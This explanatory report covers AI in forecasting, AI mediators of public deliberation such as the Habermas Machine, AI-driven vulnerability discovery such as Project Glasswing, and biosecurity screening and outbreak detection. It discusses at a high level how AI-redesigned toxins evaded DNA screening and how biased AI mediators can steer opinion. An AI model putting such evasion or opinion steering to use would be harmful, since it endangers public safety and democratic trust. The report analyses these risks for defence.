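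Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, which makes the forecast harder to judge. If a system gives an outbreak a 70 per cent chance and officials respond in time to prevent it, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though it served the public well. A published forecast can also cause what it predicts, as when a warning that a bank may fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. This gives the owner of a trusted system some influence over events, and small distortions are hard to detect. If an event has a 30 per cent chance and the owner reports 40 per cent, the expected Brier score rises only from 0.21 to 0.22, so outsiders would need a long record to notice. Comparing several independent systems would help, as would a prediction market in which many of them trade.

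Private forecasts could give organisations with the best tools a lasting information advantage, but competition may limit it. The founder who made $2 million did not expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Accuracy may also have a limit. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what remains unpredictable is due to chance. The results so far fit their prediction, but they would also be expected if AI were improving steadily and had only just reached the human level. Even if AI becomes no more accurate, a private owner would still gain from its speed, since it can search hundreds of markets for mispriced contracts while a human expert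 studies one.

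## AI as a mediator in public deliberation

Forecasters can estimate what a new bus lane would do to traffic, but residents have to decide whether they want one. Governments usually learn what residents want through elections, surveys and public meetings. Some also hold citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group studies an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equal influence, mass participation and careful discussion are hard to combine. Elections, for example, give everyone an equal vote but don't require discussion, and only a few people can take part in an assembly. AI might ease this trade-off because it can read thousands of opinions and draft a common position within seconds.

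### One round of the Habermas Machine

The *Habermas Machine* is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room, so participants never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had groups of about five people spend roughly 15 minutes on each question:

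1. Each person privately writes an opinion, typically about 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The program treats these predictions as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates. Participants then rank those themselves to choose a winner.
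5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The models draft and rank new statements in the light of the criticisms. Participants rank these too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The election compares candidate statements in pairs. Suppose five people are choosing whether to lower the voting age now (A), try it in local elections first (B), or keep it at 18 (C). Two prefer A, then B, then C; two prefer C, then B, then A; and the fifth prefers B, then A, then C. Only one person ranks B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so the compromise wins. If the fifth person had preferred A to B, however, A would have won and the two people who wanted to keep the age at 18 would have got nothing. The voting rule alone does not protect a minority, so its protection depends heavily on which candidates the model writes and how it responds to criticism.

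Pol.is, an open-source platform, handles large groups more simply. Participants post short statements, such as "buses should run on Sundays", and vote on one another's. The software clusters people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the clusters and which have support in all of them. The bridging algorithm behind Community Notes uses a similar idea. Pol.is produces a map of opinion rather than a text that a group could adopt. Because it uses only votes, it cannot detect that two people want Sunday buses for different reasons.

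### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, but saw no clear difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

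The process also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have helped. The AI may not have been essential, because opinions converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won.

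In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a proportionate weight, also 29 per cent, and that this rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms. Although minority opinions gained weight in the statements, people's views still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

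The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Separate groups may have moved in the same direction because they found the same good arguments, or because the AI nudged them all the same way. Groups that received more slanted statements moved slightly more in the direction of the slant, but the difference could be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring but does not rule out a small bias.

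### From five people to thousands

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by the machine's developers, considers whether it could resolve Fishkin's trade-off. They argue for mass participation on the grounds that language models can now read far more text at once than in 2022. But they concede that statements for large groups might be short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But a minority of 100 people spread evenly would have only one member at each table, and if the tables' statements left out that person's view, the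 later stages could not recover it.

On equality, they argue that the simulated election gives every participant one vote and lets designers adjust the rules, for example to give minorities more weight. But the model only predicts these votes, and it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. Participants could correct the predictions if they saw them. Another risk is that people could exaggerate their opinions to move the statement closer to their own view, and the developers do not yet know how well the machine would withstand this when real political interests are involved.

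The case for AI mediation is weakest on the quality of deliberation. The original machine did not check facts, so it could combine five mistaken opinions into a well-written statement that was still wrong. An AI adviser could supply evidence, but Tessler and colleagues warn that it could also steer people towards a conclusion. Meeting in person may also build trust and empathy that private exchanges with a machine do not.

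Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted people to structure deliberation around consensus. The machine's developers reply that a group statement can record both agreement and disagreement, and so prepare for a vote or negotiation. This is reasonable, but the machine selects statements for predicted approval, and a vague statement may win more approval than one that sets out a real dispute.

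### Consultations in practice

A consultation in Warren County, Kentucky, combined Pol.is with *Sensemaker*, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that uses a language model to sort and summarise comments. The county, which expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050, spent a month in early 2025 asking people what they wanted the area to become. Nearly 8,000 residents posted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics. *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people* (Woodruff and Carlson) reported 80 per cent agreement on more than half of the ideas.

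That level of agreement is encouraging, but participants were self-selected, and each voted on only about 125 ideas on average. People also agree more easily on a goal than on who should pay for it. According to *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which examined the votes for the county's next comprehensive plan, residents broadly supported affordable housing but were more divided over rent regulation and taxes. Support for bike lanes and trails weakened where they required large tax increases or made driving harder.

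The results reached decision-makers. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be?*) that over 80 per cent of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. The county then asked the federal government for riverfront funding, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Volunteer groups of local leaders reviewed the results and drew up recommendations, and the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) lists riverfront investment as a priority. This is good evidence that the consultation influenced the plan, but weaker evidence that it changed a decision, since local leaders might have wanted to develop the riverfront anyway. The comprehensive plan, due in 2027, will be a harder test because it will guide zoning and public investment, where some people stand to lose.

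Other governments have used AI mainly to read what residents write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, analysed more than 4,000 long answers about a disputed use of land. California's state programme, Engaged California, began with how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

AI removes one obstacle to acting on public opinion by speeding up the analysis, but it does not make officials more willing to use the results. The Warren County project team estimated that Sensemaker saved 28 days of work, according to Apolitical. But Gordon (2026), drawing on nearly two decades of work with local governments, says in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that they seldom do anything with the opinions they collect. Holding a meeting brings officials political credit, while analysing the answers brings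 little and may create expectations they cannot meet.

### Losing the practice of deliberating

A citizens' assembly can benefit its members as well as produce recommendations. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that deliberation trains people to listen, give reasons, tolerate conflict and reach a shared judgement, and that these abilities weaken without use. They borrow David Krakauer's test of whether an ability remains when the tool is taken away. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, but people who have always used a calculator may not be able to.

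By this test, automatic transcription and translation do almost no harm. An AI summary takes some practice away from participants, but it may be worthwhile if they then question and revise it. The greatest harm would come from letting AI make sense of a discussion for participants, or spare them from facing people who disagree. Chwalisz and colleagues list consensus generators that avoid human encounters among the harmful uses, and the Habermas Machine fits that description.

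They acknowledge that researchers have not yet tested many of these tools in this way, so the loss of skill is a plausible prediction, not a finding. Users of the Habermas Machine still have to explain their opinions and criticise a draft, which is more deliberation than most people do when they answer a survey. The objection is stronger if officials use the machine to replace an assembly that would otherwise have taken place.

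Some AI tools also help people prepare for deliberation or practise it, while leaving them to decide what they think. In Japan, some assembly members hear an expert and then use a tool called Cartographer to answer questions about what they think and what they do not understand. The group reviews the answers together before the discussion starts. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which people learn to find consensus by practising with AI characters based on real people's views.

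An *AI representative* deliberates on a person's behalf while that person is absent, so it takes over much more of the work. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform for such agents, described in *HABERMOLT*. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion, rank the group statements and propose new ones. Someone with two jobs could have a say in dozens of decisions without attending a meeting.

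The early results are discouraging. Opinions that agents wrote without asking their users were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical in content) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The agents' opinions may have reflected what the language model usually writes instead of what their users think. The comparison is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews.

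Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have checked. Elected politicians also speak for people who are not paying attention, but journalists and opponents watch what they say. An agent's mistake may be visible only to the user who has stopped checking. A council could count 10,000 such opinions as broad participation even if most of them came from the same model's assumptions.

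### Who controls the wording

Whoever runs a mediator can influence the outcome without silencing anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI rewrites the opinions people exchange, and finds that the network can amplify a small bias. As a simplified example, suppose each person's view is 20 per cent their own starting opinion and 80 per cent what others seem to think, and the AI makes every message sound 1 point more favourable to a policy. People move slightly towards the policy, and the AI then tilts their new messages too. Average opinion eventually settles 4 points higher, where the shift sustains itself: 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4.

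Bias has fewer chances to build up in the Habermas Machine because it stops after two drafts, and participants can criticise or reject a visibly slanted statement. But they can choose only among the statements they see. An operator could remove every candidate that mentions a policy's cost, and the group might still endorse one of the others. Combining groups in several stages would also give the operator several chances to slant the text. HABERMOLT reduces this danger by letting every agent propose statements, so no central model controls what is on the ballot, although agents built on the same model may share its bias.

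Summaries of consultations are easier to slant because participants usually do not vote on them. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into a "community impact" category or leave them out. This can happen without anyone intending it, because AI summaries tend to omit rare views and understate disagreements. Officials who have not read the comments will not notice.

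Weinberg recommends independent tests of whether a tool preserves minority views as well as human summarisers do, and a ban on tools that fail. Participants should also be able to see how the AI classified their comments and object. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* similarly calls for summaries that people can trace to the original evidence. Pol.is makes part of this easier because anyone with the voting data can recount the support for an idea without relying on the summary. In Warren County, planners could reorganise the votes under their own headings instead of Sensemaker's topics.

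Public bodies need enough expertise to carry out such checks. Weinberg finds that most lack it, that no established international standard exists for these tools, and that a few private companies control much of the technology. In Warren County, Jigsaw approached the government with the idea and supplied the software that summarised the answers. Nothing suggests that the summaries were slanted, but a county that cannot examine or replace the tool has to trust the company that provides it.

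## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

A county that cannot examine its software also has to trust that outsiders cannot break into it. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes. A mistake that someone could use to steal data or take over a machine is called a *vulnerability*, and defenders try to repair vulnerabilities before attackers find them. AI has made them much cheaper to find, but repairs still depend on people and have fallen behind.

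### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a million home computers all use the same free program to open compressed files, and the program has a flaw. Protecting them takes five steps:

1. Find the flaw. A researcher or an AI model reads the code, or tries it on unusual files, and notices that it misbehaves.
2. Confirm it. Someone reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and checks whether anyone has already reported it. Security teams call this *triage*.
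3. Write a fix, or *patch*. This job falls to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers.
4. Test the patch. It has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.
5. Install it. Home computers may update themselves overnight, but the hospital may wait months for a supplier to approve the new version.

People who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers release one quickly. The details help users see why they need to update, but they also show attackers where to look, so publication puts unpatched machines in more danger.

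AI has sped up finding flaws more than confirming or fixing them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. AI can also draft patches and help confirm flaws and test repairs. But people still judge many of the flaw reports, approve the patches and decide when to install them.

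### When more searching favours the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra spending by both sides tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. In a simple model that illustrates why, an attacker and a defender independently search a program that has 100 flaws. A side that makes an effort of x finds a share of 1 − e^(−x), so each extra unit of effort uncovers about 63 per cent of the flaws that side has not yet found. When both sides make the same effort, the share of flaws that only the attacker finds is (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x).

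| Effort by each side | Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws the attacker can use if users never install a fifth of the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 23 |

The number of flaws known only to the attacker peaks at 25, when each side finds half of all the flaws, and then falls as the two sides find more of the same flaws.

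The last column is less encouraging, because users do not install every fix. At an effort of 3, the defender finds 95 flaws, but users install fixes for only 76 of them. The attacker knows about 95 per cent of the 24 that remain, or about 23. More searching by both sides cannot bring this number below 20. In general, if each side finds a share p of the flaws and users install a share s of the fixes, the attacker can use a share p(1 − sp) of the flaws. This share is largest when p = 1/(2s), so if users install half of the fixes or fewer, extra effort by both sides always helps the attacker.

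It also matters who searches first. If the defender has reached an effort of 3 while the attacker is at 0.69, and users install every fix, the attacker has only two or three usable flaws. If the efforts are reversed, the attacker has about 48. This difference is the main argument for letting defenders use a strong model first.

Real software differs from the model in several ways. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. But programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, and one serious flaw can do more damage than twenty minor ones. The shift towards defence also doesn't occur in every field. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation among military technologies, and some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Software is more hopeful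 because a program has a limited number of flaws and a patch costs almost nothing to copy.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The systems worked on real *open-source* programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code in C and Java, two widely used programming languages.

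The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. DARPA said each successful task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $152. Its results page lists success rates of 86 per cent for finding flaws and 68 per cent for patching them, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. Those rates would match the counts of 54 and 43 if the organisers had scored 63 flaws instead of 70.

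The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. The failure to patch C is a significant weakness because much of the internet's basic software is written in it. The contest is good evidence that AI can find flaws and draft repairs cheaply. It is weaker evidence that those repairs would reach users, because it didn't test whether maintainers would accept the patches or whether organizations such as hospitals would install them.

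### Project Glasswing

The largest effort so far to use such systems began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, according to CyberScoop, it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries.

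One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers have patched both.

Companies that own their code have moved quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) says Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By July, Project Glasswing's partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and includes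 flaws that had not been fixed.

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects, where the public can follow the repairs. The table combines Anthropic's May update and November dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with a copy of the May dashboard figures from Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
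| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6 per cent of reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. That is an improvement, but thousands of reported flaws remained open, and most candidates had not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without outside review.

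Much of the delay is due to a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using a generally available Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

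### Disputes over the results

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check that the details match when it releases them. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards, but outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the finding matters.

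The security company VulnCheck compared 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and called the result a staggering failure. The comparison is too harsh because it counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches, and because most of the findings are unreviewed candidates. However, Anthropic's own figures do not agree. Garrity (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202.

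Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger do not support VulnCheck's further inference that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity's September review gives better evidence for that concern, because he found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

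His criticism of the flaws' quality is more convincing. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so a confirmed finding can still waste a volunteer's time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 34 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, and had confirmed six as minor ones. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so other projects may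 have more flaws left to find.

In October Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up for it. This shortens Anthropic's queue but shifts triage to maintainers, who were already short of time. Letting AI write and approve patches without human review would save more labour, but The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. The scanning service that TNW (2026) described in August currently requires a person to approve every patch before it is applied.

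### What the model added

Glasswing's large totals do not prove that Mythos Preview was much better than other models at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners were also searching much harder than before. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to separate the model's ability from the extra searching. It distinguished finding a flaw from *exploiting* it, which means making the program do something its owner did not authorise.

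Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Its index of about fifteen tests put the model about seven months ahead, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was also ahead in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but the surge in spending could account for much of this. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. When Mythos Preview first examined curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

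Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage for defenders was probably in triage. A model that can demonstrate a flaw in a test environment gives the maintainer good evidence that the flaw is real, which saves hours of checking. Curl's later batch of reports suggests that this advantage is less dependable than it seemed in June. Worryingly, the clearest improvement was in a skill that attackers need. Epoch AI expected that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

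### Attacks and patching delays in 2026

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent. That is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities, which was 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026 and 1.9 per cent a year earlier. VulnCheck had credited 442 published flaws to Anthropic by November, and attackers had used two of them. Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's reviews of Glasswing, told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models were for now more likely to help defenders than attackers.

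These rates are only moderately reassuring. They leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers need only a few useful flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. If AI finds thousands of minor flaws, the percentage of known flaws that attackers use will fall even if the number of attacks rises. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly published serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

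Attackers may also be getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws with evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29 to 23 per cent. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws in the American government's catalogue of known attacks, which goes back years. In 47 per cent of cases, an attack was confirmed more than a year after publication. Many victims therefore had plenty of time to protect themselves.

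Organisations often fail to use that time. Verizon's annual survey of more than 13,000 organisations found that they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. The median repair took 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier (Tenable, 2026). The ratings company Moody's found a median of 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). The studies measured different organisations, but both medians far exceed the three days that American government guidance now allows for the most dangerous flaws.

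The model's assumption that users skip only a fifth of fixes looks optimistic given these numbers. If users installed 26 per cent of fixes, an attacker could use about 72 of the 100 flaws when both sides search at an effort of 3, and more searching would raise that number. This estimate somewhat overstates the danger, because Verizon's figure excludes partly finished repairs. But it suggests that many organisations would benefit more from installing existing patches than from finding new flaws.

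Choosing which patches to install first is also getting harder. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that submissions to the public register of vulnerabilities rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026 the American agency that adds details to the register has given priority to flaws already under attack and those in government or critical software. It still lists the others but does not plan to analyse them right away. Organisations can reduce their dependence on any single patch. Anthropic's advice includes requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off risky default settings, and keeping detailed logs so that staff notice an intruder sooner.

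### Removing whole classes of flaws

Patches repair flaws one at a time, but programmers can also write software in which certain flaws cannot occur. In C, programmers must manage the computer's memory themselves. If a C program sets aside room for 32 characters and receives 40, the extra eight can overwrite whatever is stored next to it. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust have checks that normally prevent this.

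Rewriting old C code in such a language would remove many of the flaws that AI is now finding. About two thirds of the 95 or so individual vulnerability records on Anthropic's November dashboard describe memory errors. If a rewrite removed two thirds of the 100 flaws in the model, the number an attacker could use at an effort of 3 would drop from 23 to about 8. Maintainers could seldom take on such rewrites when people had to do all the work. AI agents can translate code much faster, then run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference.

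A rewrite can introduce new mistakes or change odd behaviour that other programs rely on, and it doesn't help an old hospital scanner that cannot run the new version. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks where they need to, and at least one memory error on Anthropic's list was in a Rust file. Many other flaws have nothing to do with memory, including the two found by Anthropic that attackers have used. One concerned database queries and the other login sessions.

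*Formal verification* can rule out more kinds of mistake. Programmers write a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, although seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI is well suited to this work because a separate program checks each step of a proof and rejects any faulty one, however plausible it looks. TNW reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, part of which will go to designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

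A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something important. Suppose a bank requires only that a transfer never change the total amount of money in its accounts. A program that always paid the wrong person could satisfy that rule. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. But within those limits, the bank does not have to trust the company whose AI wrote the code. It can run the proof checker itself and have its own experts read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

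## Preventing, detecting and containing biological attacks and pandemics

AI speeds up the design and analysis behind biological defences far more than the physical work they require. Defenders can copy a software patch to a million computers overnight, but they have to test a vaccine against a new virus on volunteers, make it in factories and inject it one person at a time. The table lists four defences, roughly in the order an attacker's pathogen would encounter them. All but the first also work against natural pandemics.

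| Defence | What AI can add | What sets the pace | Must defenders know the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Recognising redesigned threats | Getting every supplier to screen | Largely |
| Watching for outbreaks | Picking out unfamiliar genetic material | Collecting and sequencing samples | No |
| Cleaning indoor air | Very little | Installing equipment in buildings | No |
| Vaccines and drugs | Designing molecules | Clinical trials and factories | Usually |

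### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers often order genes from companies that make DNA to specification and ship it within days. *DNA synthesis screening* means checking each order before filling it. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known toxins and dangerous pathogens. Staff then look into any match, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus. The comparison depends on how good the list of known sequences is. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that governments do not organise their lists of dangerous agents by genetic sequence, so an industry consortium has been building a shared database. In 2025 the consortium spun off a body that is working with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should catch.

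AI can now redesign proteins, and a redesigned toxin may no longer resemble anything on the list used to screen orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers, found that thousands of redesigned variants got past existing screening software. The researchers handled this like a software flaw, telling suppliers and the makers of screening tools in confidence, and the makers updated their tools before the study came out. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint from the same project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that not all the tools had detected such designs reliably before the updates. Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

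This is good evidence that developers can repair screening software once they know about a gap. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the gap was, because the team used computer predictions to judge which designs would work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) found that the updated tools also held up in a harder test, two of them after further upgrades, but that better design software could eventually defeat them. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for what a sequence would do instead of what it looks like, starting with toxins as the easiest case, but no such tool is ready for everyday use.

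The slowest part is getting every supplier to screen, because one company's checks don't cover orders placed with another. British guidance is voluntary. A new American policy covers federally funded science, and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the American security organisation the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls on Congress to cover everyone else. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees unusually broad support for a legal requirement from both American parties and the industry. If foreign suppliers had to screen to sell to American customers, many might adopt the practice without a treaty. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

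Cost and secrecy are also obstacles because governments hesitate to burden their own companies and customers do not want to reveal valuable designs. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that keeps orders private and can also run on benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its developers expect screening to prevent most people from obtaining credible pandemic agents for many years, but they too expect advances in protein design to make screening gradually less effective.

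### Spotting a new pathogen

Screening can't stop a virus that jumps from animals to people, so health authorities also need to detect outbreaks early. An ordinary test looks for one known pathogen, but *metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a virus nobody has seen before. Laboratories can use it on wastewater, which pools material from thousands of people, or on samples from patients whose ordinary tests found nothing. Software then compares millions of fragments with the genomes of known organisms. AI can help by flagging a fragment that looks like part of an unfamiliar virus, or one that becomes more common every week.

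Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, they increase 32-fold (2⁵) in 15 days. A health authority that detects the outbreak 15 days earlier could then start responding at, for example, 100 infections instead of 3,200. A city's contact tracers might be able to handle 100 infections but not 3,200. If infections doubled only every ten days, detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier would reduce the number of infections at the start of the response by a factor of less than three. The advantage disappears if officials spend the 15 days deciding what to do.

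A lead of about this size is realistic, at least for variants of a known virus. In San Diego in 2021, researchers who sequenced wastewater found new coronavirus variants up to 14 days before clinical testing did. Knowing which virus to look for made this much easier.

More sequencing can also reveal a new virus earlier. Suppose a laboratory needs ten fragments of the virus to recognise it. If the laboratory reads 100 million fragments from each sample, it will detect the virus once one fragment in ten million comes from it. With a billion fragments, it will detect the virus at a tenth of that level, which is 3.3 doublings, or about ten days, earlier. Better software would have the same effect if it could recognise the virus from one fragment instead of ten.

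But software cannot find a virus in a sample that nobody has collected. If a treatment plant sends one sample a week, a virus that has just become detectable will go unsampled for three and a half days on average, while infections more than double. Cutting the computer analysis from a day to a minute saves one day, which means about a fifth fewer infections by the time the virus is found. False alarms also cause delays. A network that tests 200 sites every day and wrongly raises the alarm on one sample in a thousand will have 73 false alarms a year. Officials will therefore want a second sample before they close anything, and if that takes three days, infections will double again.

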